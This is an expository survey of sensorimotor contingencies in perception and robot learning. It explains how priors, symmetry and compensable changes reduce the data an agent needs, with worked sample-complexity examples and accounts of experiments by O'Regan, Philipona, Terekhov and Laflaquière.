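# Sensorimotor contingencies and the priors an agent needs to learn them

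## What are sensorimotor contingencies, and what counts as a prior?

A sensorimotor contingency is a regular way in which an agent's sensory input changes when the agent acts. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a person, an insect, a robot, or a program that plays a video game. When a person turns their head to the left, everything in view slides to the right. The image on their retina expands as they walk forward and contracts as they back away. Pak observes in *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2023) that these laws are so mundane that people mostly don't notice them.

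Unless a newborn animal or a newly built robot already has the link between turning and sliding built in, it has to learn the link from experience, which takes time and can do damage. How much experience it needs depends on its priors. A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others before it has enough data to choose between them. Two likely candidates for useful priors are the assumptions that the world contains persistent objects and that these objects move roughly according to Newton's laws.

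### The sensorimotor theory

*A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) gives the usual definition of sensorimotor contingencies: "the structure of the rules governing the sensory changes produced by various motor actions". In the paper's example, engineers are steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster scrambles the control cable. The screens and dials no longer make sense, and the levers no longer do what they did. The engineers can still recover by pulling levers and watching how the readings change.

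O'Regan and Noë argue that the brain faces the same problem, because nothing in a nerve signal marks it as coming from the eye or the ear. Seeing differs from hearing in how the signals change when a person moves. Blinking blanks the retinal image but does not affect sound. Turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, and moving towards the source makes the sound louder without much change in pitch. Some of these rules depend on the sense organ, and others on the thing sensed. For example, a person who walks around a pitcher sees its handle disappear and reappear, which never happens with a bottle.

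One of their examples is important for learning. When the eye moves along a very long straight line, every receptor that lay under the line's image still lies under it, so the stimulation does not change. This would hold even if someone had rewired the optic nerve at random or crumpled the retina. A learner could therefore, in principle, identify straightness without knowing how its own eye encodes anything.

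O'Regan and Noë name Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist who wrote on the subject from the 1960s, as their main inspiration. MacKay described a blind person holding a bottle. If the hand stays still, the skin soon adapts and very little sensation reaches the brain, yet the person feels a whole bottle. MacKay argued that this is because the nervous system is ready for what the hand would feel if it moved, such as a narrowing towards the neck or a rough edge where the glass meets the label.

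### A thesis about perceiving and a thesis about learning

This work has led to two separate claims. The philosophical claim is that perceiving consists in mastery of sensorimotor contingencies. Mastery here means practical know-how, like a cyclist's, that a person need not be able to put into words. This claim is much stronger than the observation that people move in order to see better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015), nobody disputes that action is an instrument of perception, but there is disagreement about whether action, or the capacity for it, is part of what perception is.

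Several commentators on the 2001 article objected that people perceive without acting, since they dream, recognise pictures flashed too briefly for the eye to move, and go on seeing when paralysed. O'Regan and Noë replied that their theory had never required movement, only knowledge of how movement would change the sensation. A paralysed person has this knowledge provided she once had some control over what she saw. O'Regan and Degenaar, in *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, later compared the perceiver to a jeweller who is exercising a skill even while holding still to solder a ring. The reply meets the objection, but it makes present experience depend on knowledge from the past, which O'Regan and Noë grant the brain must represent somehow. It also leaves open the case of someone who never controlled her visual input.

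From here on, this report considers the claim that an agent can learn about the world by finding sensorimotor contingencies. This claim does not depend on whether O'Regan and Noë are right about consciousness.

*Grounding Perception* (Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues, 2018) formalizes sensorimotor contingencies for a naive agent, one that receives sensory signals and sends motor signals without being told what either means. The agent's sensory state S depends on its motor state M through a law φ, written S = φ_E(M). The law changes with E, the state of the environment, which the agent cannot observe. In any realistic setting φ is far too complicated to learn whole, so the agent has to learn it in pieces.

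Their simplest simulation had one motor, which turned one distance sensor, and a wall that sometimes moved. The program turned the sensor at random, sorted the resulting pairs of motor and sensor readings into 430 groups, and counted how often each group followed each other group. It then looked for sets of groups that mostly followed one another. When the wall had 15 possible positions, the sets matched those positions, although nothing in the program specified that there was a wall. However, the method requires the wall to move less often than the agent does. This is an assumption about the world, built into a learner that its designers describe as naive.

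The psychologist Richard Held thought that learners must make the movements themselves, based on experiments with prisms that shift the visual image sideways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his subjects either swept a visible hand back and forth in time with a metronome or let an experimenter sweep it for them at the same rate. They saw the same thing either way, but only those who moved their own hand adapted to the prisms. Later experimenters, however, found adaptation in people whose hands someone else moved, and even in people who kept still, as long as the mismatch between seen and felt position was conspicuous. Acting seems to be an especially good source of information about sensorimotor links, but not the only one. *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, arguing that a record of what the machine commanded, felt and then observed contains information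 that video alone lacks.

The contingencies an agent meets also depend on its behaviour. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies*, complain that the term had been used for several different things. They use "sensorimotor environment" for all the sensory changes that a given body and its surroundings make possible, whatever the agent does, and "sensorimotor habitat" for the paths the agent actually takes through those possibilities. They compare the environment to a room, whose walls limit what a person can do inside it but do not determine whether the person meditates or exercises. When a person handles a sponge, the fact that pressure rises as the fingers close belongs to the environment, while the person's rhythm of squeezing until the sponge resists and then letting go belongs to the habitat. Squeezing shows the person how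 soft the sponge is, which light stroking would not.

Buhrmann and his co-authors also evolved a small simulated agent that had to approach narrow humps and avoid wide ones, using one distance sensor. The agent could not tell a narrow hump from a wide one by any single reading, so it moved back and forth across the slope and relied on how the readings changed. A learner therefore gets data only from the habitat. Laflaquière and colleagues make the same point about their method, in which an agent cannot learn the contingency behind a transition that its behaviour never produces.

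### The learning problem in symbols

The standard way to write the problem comes from control theory:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)) + noise

Here s(t) is the state of the world, including the agent's body, at time t; a(t) is the action; and f is the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses a slightly more general form, in which the noise can enter anywhere in f, and adds a second equation for what the agent observes: o(t) = q(s(t)) plus a separate noise term. The agent receives o and usually has no direct access to s.

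The turning head fits this scheme. Let the head point in direction h and a lamp stand in direction p, both measured in degrees to the left of some fixed mark. The state is the pair (h, p), and the observation is the lamp's direction relative to the gaze, o = p − h. Turning 10 degrees to the left raises h by 10 and lowers o by 10, so the lamp appears 10 degrees further to the right. The contingency is that the view shifts by the size of the turn, in the opposite direction. This is how f appears in the agent's observations, and it holds only while the lamp stays still. If someone carries the lamp 10 degrees to the left during the turn, the agent sees no change.

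Some formal work on contingencies assumes that only the agent's own actions change its sensations. One example is the linear theory that Pak describes, in which a sensation is a list of numbers and an action is a matrix that multiplies it. Hemion (2016), in *Discovering Latent States for Model Learning*, gives an example of the problem a hidden state creates. Over part of its range of movement, an agent gets one of two readings from the same posture, depending on something outside it. If the agent predicts from posture alone, it can only guess between them. To do better, it must keep an internal estimate of the outside cause.

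Learners can acquire several kinds of model from such experience. A forward model predicts the next state or sensation from the current one and an action. For example, if a lamp is straight ahead and the agent turns 10 degrees left, the model predicts that the lamp will be 10 degrees to the right. An inverse model takes two successive states and infers the action that led from one to the other. More than one action can fit the same two states, since a robot that pushes a locked door ends up in front of a closed door whether it pushes gently or hard.

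A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes, which an agent uses to predict or plan. A world model that includes actions among its inputs is a forward model. Authors differ on how broadly to define the term. Zhu includes any learned representation that captures something of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, while *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) includes only models that predict how the world will develop, which excludes inverse models. The narrower definition is clearer here. It still includes models that predict without reference to actions, which can leave out important information about how actions change the environment. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a system that correctly predicts the order of traffic lights but does not capture how anyone could change it.

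### Where a prior can sit

A prior is most explicit when it is a probability distribution. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability in advance, multiplies it by the probability of the new data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose an agent glances at a table and fails to see a cup that was there a moment ago, and that something blocks the view of a cup one time in five. An agent that began 90 per cent sure that the cup was still there should now be about 64 per cent sure, while one that began at 50 per cent should drop to about 17. After the same glance, the first agent should think the cup is probably there and the second should think it is probably gone. Zhu describes how filtering methods, which estimate a hidden state from noisy observations, repeat this calculation at every time step, using the forward model to supply the prior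 for the next one. A prior over f, the rule by which things change, lasts longer than a prior about where things are now and matters more for learning.

Priors can also lie in an agent's architecture, where they are less visible. The wiring of a neural network makes some functions easy to represent and others hard or impossible. For instance, a recurrent network feeds its earlier internal state back in as an input, which gives it a form of memory. Hemion mentions this kind of network as a common answer to the problem of hidden causes. A designer can go further and hand-pick the few quantities the learner will use to describe its situation. Hemion argues that many successes in robot learning relied on this, and that the designer had given the learner part of the solution before learning began.

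A training objective can also carry a prior, because it determines which features of the input are worth keeping. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes training a network to work out which action took place between two observations. Moving clouds and flickering backgrounds don't help with that task, so the network tends to discard them. The objective therefore favors whatever the agent's own actions affect. This is often sensible, but the network may also discard things the agent needs to notice, such as a ball rolling towards a robot that did nothing to set it in motion.

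Finally, a prior can come from earlier training. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which presents a model for robots and other physical machines, describes a family of systems that learn from video how scenes change, then use that knowledge as a prior when they learn to act. The knowledge is a prior for the robot's new task, even though the system acquired it from experience, possibly an enormous amount.

### Sample efficiency and generalisation

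Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A figure for it means little without that level and the unit of experience, which may be single actions, whole attempts at a task or hours of running time. Sample efficiency is especially important on physical robots because, as Zhu notes, real interactions take time and money, exploratory movements can break things, and most real situations can't be reset to exactly the same starting point. Simulators avoid these problems, but skills learned in simulation often transfer badly to the real world because the simulator differs from it.

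Generalisation is how well a learner performs in situations it did not meet in training. Researchers call these situations "out of distribution" when they differ in kind from the training ones. If a robot learns about turning its head in one office, working in another office is a mild test of generalisation. Fitting the robot with a different lens is a harder test, because that changes the link between movement and sensation.

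The lamp example shows how a prior affects both. Suppose one learner assumes nothing about turning and fills in a table with an entry for each combination of 360 lamp directions and 360 possible turns. The table has 129,600 entries, and the learner can't predict the result of a combination until it has filled in that entry. A second learner assumes that the view always shifts in proportion to the turn, so it has only one number to find. Without noise, it can find that number from one turn and then predict turns it has never made. But if the new lens stretches the edges of the picture more than the middle, the shift is no longer proportional. The second learner will then keep making errors however long it practises, while the first learner's table will slowly become accurate.

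People experience a version of this when they change their glasses. O'Regan and Noë point out that someone with a new prescription sees distortions for a while whenever they move their head. In the nineteenth century, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz produced a stronger effect with prisms that shifted his view 16 to 18 degrees to the left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first reached too far to the left, became accurate again after a number of trials, and then missed to the right when he took the prisms off.

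## Why can an agent not learn from experience alone?

A learner that fills in a table of lamp directions and turns can predict only the combinations it has already tried. To predict the rest from the data alone, it would have to find a pattern in the filled entries and extend it to the empty ones. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume doubted that anything could justify such a step. Mathematicians have since made his doubt precise and worked out how much particular assumptions reduce the data a learner needs.

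### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compared learning algorithms by their errors on cases outside the training data. It proved that, loosely speaking, any two algorithms each outperform the other in equally many possible worlds. Researchers call this the no-free-lunch theorem.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has pressed three of four buttons and noted whether each one turned on a light. Two possible worlds fit what it has seen, one in which the fourth button works and one in which it doesn't. If both worlds are equally likely, any prediction about the fourth button has an even chance of being right. The same is true with a thousand buttons, because for every world in which a pattern continues, there is another that matches the data so far and then breaks the pattern.

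The theorem applies even to methods that seem beyond question, such as cross-validation, in which a scientist holds back some of the data and picks the algorithm that best predicts it. Wolpert also considered "anti-cross-validation", which picks the algorithm that predicts it worst, and proved that across all possible worlds this method beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. He later remarked in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would use anti-cross-validation. Scientists must therefore hold some prior that favours cross-validation, although nobody has managed to write it down.

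The theorem is limited because it gives equal weight to all possible worlds, nearly all of which have no regularity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice, because real problems share a great deal of structure. Wolpert agrees that nobody should take the equal weighting as a description of the real world, but he points out that knowing that the real weights are unequal does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. The algorithm's bias has to match the real world.

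These two positions are compatible. A learner that expects regularities will do well in a world that has them, but it has still made an assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, add that the theorem treats an algorithm as taking in only data. In their view, many standard algorithms also take in a model, which the user has to supply. Learning theory can then show that an algorithm is good given that model.

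### What a prior saves on a small grid

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give a guarantee of this kind in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. Let H be the set of hypotheses that the learner is willing to consider, and |H| the number of them. Suppose that one of them is true, that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the future cases, and that the learner picks any hypothesis that fits every example. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate will be at most ε if the number of examples m satisfies

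m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

To prove the bound, we call a hypothesis bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound. The bound grows with the logarithm of |H|, so doubling the number of hypotheses requires only 14 more examples when ε is 0.05.

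Suppose an agent sees the whole of a 10×10 grid of white squares with a black dot on it. The grid wraps around, so a dot that leaves on the right comes back on the left. The agent has four actions, each moving the dot one square in some direction, and it must predict the next picture from the present one and the action. For each example, an experimenter puts the dot on a random square and picks a random action, because the examples would not be independent if the agent wandered and each state followed from the last. The goal is to be 95 per cent confident that the agent will be right at least 95 per cent of the time, so ε and δ are both 0.05.

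With no prior over 100-pixel black-and-white images, the agent must allow for 2^100 pictures, or about 10^30, and each picture combined with each action might lead to any other picture. If the agent instead assumes that there is one object, a dot with a position, only 400 combinations remain, from 100 positions and four actions. In each, the dot may stay put or move in one of four ways. If the agent also assumes that an action moves the dot the same way everywhere, it has to learn only one move for each of the four actions.

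| What the agent assumes | ln\|H\| | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the images | 3.5 × 10^32 | 7 × 10^33 |
| One object with a position | 644 | 12,936 |
| One object, and each action has the same effect everywhere | 6.4 | 189 |

At a billion examples a second, the first row would take more than ten million times the age of the universe.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. An agent that assumes uniform effects and chooses its own actions needs only four examples, one for each action. The figure in the first row is even further above what is needed. Only 100 of the possible pictures show a single dot, so an agent that memorised what followed each picture and action would know every single-dot case after 400 combinations. But two dots can make 4,950 pictures, and the agent would have seen none of them. The object assumption therefore helps mainly when scenes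 vary.

In a world where any picture might turn up, an agent needs an astronomical amount of data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a worst-case version of the no-free-lunch theorem for yes-or-no questions, such as whether one particular square will be black. Suppose a learner has seen fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, which here means fewer than about 2.5 × 10^30. Then there is some world in which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending up with an error rate of 1/8 or more, even though another learner would make no errors in that world.

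Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, also derived a minimum number of examples that a learner needs in the worst case. Part of this bound is proportional to the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the hypotheses allow every possible combination of answers. If the agent has to predict only whether the dot will move, the VC dimension is 400 when every combination of position and action may have its own answer, and 4 when each action has the same effect everywhere. This part of the bound therefore also falls a hundredfold.

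### When the prior is wrong

If we add walls around the grid, a dot at the edge stays where it is when the agent tries to push it out. Each of the four sides has ten squares where the outward push fails, so an agent that assumes uniform effects is wrong about 40 of the 400 combinations. Its best hypothesis has an error rate of 10 per cent, and more data will not lower it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the approximation error, and distinguish it from the estimation error, which comes from having too few examples and shrinks with more. By their bound for the case where no hypothesis is exactly right, 8,102 examples are enough to bring the agent within five percentage points of its best hypothesis, which here means an error rate of at most 15 per cent. The agent that assumes only one object with a position has no approximation error, because staying put was always one of its five moves,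 so its 12,936 examples still suffice.

If the designer anticipates exceptions to the assumption of uniform effects, the agent can allow for them with far fewer examples than it would need if it gave up the assumption. For instance, it could allow for two cases, a grid that wraps around and a grid with a wall around it. That doubles its 625 hypotheses to 1,250 and raises the sufficient number of examples from 189 to 203. If it allowed for a wall between any two neighbouring squares, it would need 2,962 examples, still far fewer than the 12,936 needed without the assumption.

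### Simplicity priors

One response is to use a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simple ones, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It treats each hypothesis as a program and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. An arbitrary table for the grid's 400 combinations takes about 929 bits, while a rule with one move per action takes about 10. The table and the rule both also need some code for the grid, and adding a wall around the edge makes the rule only a little longer. The prior therefore favours uniform effects but still allows for walls.

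No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but the method has a strong guarantee. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), if a fixed program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions is bounded by the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Wolpert argues that such results do not refute no free lunch, because they assume a particular prior and then show that some algorithms do better under it. His logic is right, but the assumption is still far weaker than anything specific about dots or walls.

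A program's length depends on the language it is written in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a sequence that is all zeros so far. In an ordinary language, the shortest program that produces this sequence goes on to produce more zeros. But someone could design a "gruesome" language in which a run of zeros followed by ones has the shorter program, and a learner using that language would expect the ones. Both languages can express every program, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the ordinary one.

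The choice of language matters for sample efficiency, which is entirely about short sequences, though the usual defence is that it stops mattering in the long run. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains that any universal language can imitate any other with a translating program, so the weights differ by at most a constant factor. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, the bound on wrong predictions rises by at most 1,000. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the language is an issue only for short sequences, and suggests feeding the learner existing knowledge first, but a newborn animal can't be taught that way before it starts learning from experience. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the error bound on any given sequence is always finite but can be arbitrarily large.

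A prior based on a bad language may permanently harm an agent that acts. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose its actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI explores too little to correct its prior, so the bias can last forever. If the prior makes opening a door look disastrous, the agent never opens the door and never finds out what is behind it. A passive learner would at least see what happened when somebody else opened it.

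### What symmetry saves

The agent on the grid benefited most from assuming that each action has the same effect everywhere. Under this symmetry, shifting the whole scene does not change how far or in which direction the dot moves. There are 100 possible shifts, and the assumption reduced ln|H| by a factor of exactly 100.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove a general result of this kind. Kernel regression predicts a number for a new case from its similarity to the training cases. Their theorem applies when the true answer stays the same under a group of transformations, such as shifts or rotations, and when the learner's similarity measure respects that group. The expected error then shrinks in proportion to

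(σ² · V / n)^(s/(s + d/2))

Here n is the number of examples, σ² is the amount of noise, and s measures how smooth the true function is. V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of cases once the learner treats all transformed versions of a case as one.

If the group is finite, V is the original volume divided by the number of transformations in the group. This has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by that number, so with 100 shifts, each example counts as 100. An earlier paper, *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), found that the gain reaches this full factor only as the number of examples grows.

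A continuous group, such as all rotations, also lowers d, which changes the rate of learning itself. For example, an answer might depend on the triangle formed by three points on a sphere but not on which way the triangle is turned. Six numbers fix the points, and rotations account for three of them, so d falls from 6 to 3. If s is 6, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Making the error a thousand times smaller then takes about 5,600 times as much data instead of about 32,000 times.

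Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no other method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. They consider the result relevant to neural networks, some of which behave like kernel methods in certain conditions. But the theorem concerns regression on independent examples, and the saving may be larger or smaller for an agent that gathers its own data. The theorem also requires an exact symmetry, which a wall breaks.

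### Why a flexible agent cannot do without action effects

An agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned what its actions do, so it cannot avoid these problems. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* by showing that anyone who can question such an agent about its choices can work out approximately what each action does in each state. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly, but the proof rules out this approach for such agents.

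The proof uses bets. Suppose the grid is slippery, so that pressing "right" from a certain square moves the dot only 80 per cent of the time. An examiner asks the agent to go to that square and press "right" ten times, returning after each attempt. The agent's first action must commit it to one of two goals, either at most r successes or more than r. An agent that chooses well picks "more than r" when r is 7 or less, and "at most r" when r is 8 or more. The examiner sees the switch at 8 and estimates the probability at about 8/10. More attempts give a finer estimate.

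Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the examiner's estimate. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. Suppose that on each of these goals its chance of success is at least 1 − k times the best possible. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − k)))

With P = 0.8, n = 101 and k = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.06 of the truth. The bound tightens as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The agent may still know little about very rare outcomes.

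The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the rules never change, and that the agent sees the full state and does not act at random. It does not cover agents that consider only the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices.

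The goals in the proof are rather contrived, and an agent that did well at ordinary tasks might fail at them. Richens and colleagues tested a weaker condition in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average as long as the agents did well on most of the long goals.

Together, the examiner's estimates make up a forward model. A flexible agent must therefore contain knowledge of the effects of its actions in some form, and it has to learn this knowledge unless a designer or evolution built it in. The theorem does not show that the agent uses this knowledge when it plans, or how much experience the learning takes.

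Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state, provided they reach more than half of the best possible success rate. The goals must still refer to the hidden states, because an agent may not need to know the underlying world to meet goals that refer only to its observations. For example, an agent that always receives the same observation can satisfy every achievable goal about observations without knowing anything about the underlying world.

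*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to work in several environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose the dot is at the right-hand edge of either the wrap-around grid or the walled one, and the agent has to get it to the left-hand edge quickly. It should push right on the wrap-around grid and go back across on the walled one, but the picture is the same on both. The paper proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both environments must have different memory contents in each, such as a record of what happened when it last pushed against an edge.

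## How much can an agent discover about its body and space with few assumptions?

The agent on the grid needed much less data because its designer had it assume that the world held one object and that each action moved it the same way everywhere. A few researchers have tried to find out how much of this structure an agent could discover for itself, starting with only lists of incoming and outgoing numbers. Most build on an idea from the mathematician Henri Poincaré.

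### Compensable changes

Poincaré wanted to explain how a brain could arrive at geometry from nerve signals alone. As *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2018) recounts, he pointed out in 1895 that these signals lack the properties of the space people perceive. For instance, an eye's signals can vary in as many ways as it has receptors, while space has only three dimensions. He thought the agent should instead look for a particular kind of change.

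In *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2016) give the example of a red ball that moves one metre away from the person looking at it. The image on the retina changes, but the person can restore it by walking one metre in the same direction. This is a compensable change, a change in sensation that the world causes and the agent can cancel by moving. If the ball turns blue instead, walking will not make it look red again. An agent could therefore separate spatial changes from other changes, without knowing anything about space, by finding out which changes it can cancel by moving.

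Compensable changes also form what mathematicians call a group, in which two displacements in a row amount to a single displacement and every displacement can be undone by another. A group's dimension is the number of independent ways in which its transformations can vary. A rigid object in ordinary space can shift in three directions and turn about three axes, so the group of its movements has six dimensions. An agent that found six dimensions of compensable change would have good evidence that it lived in three-dimensional space.

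### Six dimensions from scrambled signals

*Is there something out there?*, by Philipona, O'Regan and a colleague, showed that an algorithm could deduce the number of dimensions of space. *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, a later paper from the same group, tested a new algorithm on a simulated rat's head. This one also found the movements possible in that space.

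The head had 90 sensors: 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, two ears and eight whiskers. Its surroundings consisted of nine light sources. It had 16 controls. Six set the position and orientation of the head, and each eye had three for its direction, one for the pupil and one for the eyelids. The researchers then used one random matrix to mix the 90 sensor readings into 300 sensory signals, and another to convert 300 motor signals into the 16 controls. The algorithm had access only to the two lists of 300 numbers.

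It first made small random movements around one posture while the lights stayed still, and recorded how the sensory signals changed. Each change is a list of 300 numbers, or an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions. When two small movements are made together, the resulting arrow is the sum of the arrows for each. All the arrows therefore lie in a flat subspace, which the algorithm found to have 14 dimensions. This is two fewer than the number of controls, because narrowing the pupil and lowering the eyelids both simply reduce the light entering the eye.

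The algorithm then held the body still while the lights moved. This time the arrows filled 27 dimensions, three for each of the nine lights.

Finally, it put the two sets of arrows together and measured the dimension of the space they jointly filled. If the body and the world changed the signals in entirely different ways, the answer would be 14 + 27 = 41. It was 35, so six dimensions belonged to both sets:

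14 + 27 − 35 = 6

A change in the signals is compensable if either a movement of the body or a movement of the lights could produce it. When the head moves forward, the signals change just as they would if all nine lights moved backward together. No head movement has the same effect as a single light moving on its own, so most of the 27 dimensions are excluded. Turning one eye is also excluded, because no movement of the lights could change that eye's view without affecting the other eye or the ears.

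The algorithm also computed motor commands that produce the six shared changes. These commands moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands had rolled the eyes and moved the eyelids at the same time. But each of the six movements was an arbitrary mixture of shifting and turning. An agent can separate the two because two shifts give the same result in either order, while two turns about different axes generally do not. Philipona and colleagues were still working on that step.

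### Why the coding of the sensors does not matter

Philipona and colleagues prove that this kind of result does not depend on how the sensors encode the world. Some pairs of changes cancel out. For example, if the head and all the lights move forward by one centimetre, the sensory signals are the same afterwards as before. Any recoding that loses no information keeps equal signals equal and different signals different, so the same pairs still cancel out. Philipona and colleagues also prove that these pairs capture everything about the link between movement and sensation that survives every such recoding.

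Their example is a light sensor of unknown make in a world with a single lamp. The reading at a given distance depends on the sensor, but any one sensor gives the same reading at all points equally far from the lamp. O'Regan and Noë's example of a straight line relies on the same principle. As an eye moves along the line, the stimulation stays the same however the optic nerve is wired.

The proof holds for any lossless code, but the algorithm needs a smooth one because it works with small changes. Encrypting the rat's signals would preserve all their information, but the slightest movement would then change them completely, and the algorithm would find no subspace to measure.

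### Matching functions and a world of sound

Terekhov and O'Regan take a different route to the same structure. Their simplest agent has one light sensor, which a muscle slides back and forth inside its body. The agent doesn't know where the sensor is and has only a reading from the muscle. It scans its surroundings, noting the light level at each muscle reading. After the surroundings shift, it scans again and looks for matches. Whenever a light level from the first scan turns up again in the second, the agent pairs the old muscle reading with the new one. The list of pairs forms a function, which the paper calls φ. (This φ links one muscle reading to another, unlike the φ of *Grounding Perception*, which links motor states to sensations.)

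Suppose, for example, that the muscle reading p is the square of the sensor's position in centimetres, and that the surroundings shift two centimetres to the right. Whatever the sensor met at position x, it now meets at x + 2. The function is therefore

φ(p) = (√p + 2)²

which pairs a reading of 1 with 9, 4 with 16 and 9 with 25. What the sensor was looking at does not appear in the formula, so a forest and a brick wall give the same function. It also makes no difference where the surroundings were before the shift. Applying the function twice gives (√p + 4)², which is the function for a shift of four centimetres. The agent knows nothing of centimetres or square roots, but it finds that a few functions account for an enormous variety of sensory changes.

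A single light sensor produces many accidental matches, but adding sensors makes them rarer. In the main simulation, the agent had nine light sensors on a movable square retina and faced 200 randomly placed lights. It scanned, jumped to a new place and scanned again, and ended up with 8,281 functions. With these functions, it could recognise that a circle and a star had made the same movement, and that two different routes led to the same place. It could also tell whether a circle had been stretched while the agent jumped. In a pilot run, the surroundings sometimes shifted and stretched at once. The functions produced by these combined changes depended heavily on the scene and contained less than 3 per cent as many matches as those for rigid shifts, so an agent could discard them by ignoring functions with few matches.

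Each scan covered 40,401 positions of the retina, so the agent took more than 300 million readings. Terekhov and O'Regan chose this grid to simplify the code, and they assume the agent has all the memory and computing power it needs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how little experience would be enough.

They also describe an agent that cannot move and perceives only sound. Its one hair cell vibrates most strongly when a note matches the cell's own frequency, which the agent can change by stiffening the cell. The agent scans the sound by sweeping the cell through its range of frequencies, as the other agent scanned the lights. When a higher note replaces a lower one, the pattern of responses shifts, and the agent can match old and new readings to get a φ function. The same functions work when a whole chord moves up or down. For this agent, transposing a chord is a displacement and the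 musical scale is space. Terekhov and O'Regan compare a piece of music, as the agent would perceive it, to a silent film in which objects appear, move around and vanish.

They suggest that physical space may not exist, and that human brains may have constructed it in a similar way. The example offers little support for this idea, because the agent's displacements correspond to something real, musical intervals. It does show that the method finds whatever changes an agent can cancel, whether or not they are movements. That distinction may not matter for an agent that only needs to predict its sensations.

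### Spatial structure from prediction alone

In these simulations, the researchers wrote programs to look for compensable changes. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) asked whether a neural network trained only to predict would learn spatial structure.

The first part of their network converts a motor state, such as the angles of an arm's joints, into three numbers. The second part predicts the next sensation from the present sensation, the three numbers for the present motor state and the three for the next one. Training rewards only accurate prediction. Spatial structure should help the network predict. For example, two postures that put the sensor in the same place always produce the same sensation, so a network that gives them the same three numbers can apply what it learns about one to the other.

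The first test used a grid of squares that wraps around. A sensor could reach 25 squares at a time, and its readings varied smoothly from square to square. Three motors controlled the sensor, but one of them had no effect. The researchers compared three kinds of experience, running each 50 times with 150,000 transitions per run. All three used the same network and differed only in the timing of the world's movements.

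| When the surroundings moved | Did nearby positions get similar numbers? | Did the numbers preserve distances? |
|---|---|---|
| During each movement of the sensor | No | No |
| Never | Yes | Partly |
| Between movements of the sensor | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, the surroundings jumped at random between the two sensations, so the network could not predict anything useful. In the second case, the network learned which positions were neighbours but distorted the distances between them. The distances were corrected when the surroundings moved, because the agent then met the same change in sensation in different parts of its range and could learn that different motor changes covered the same distance.

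The second test used a simulated three-jointed arm with a small camera in a room full of objects. The results were similar, except that the network learned some spatial structure even when the room moved during every transition. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz attribute this to the walls, since an arm stretched out to the right never got the view from the far left of the room. When the room stayed still, places that looked alike sometimes confused the network, and letting the room move between transitions solved this.

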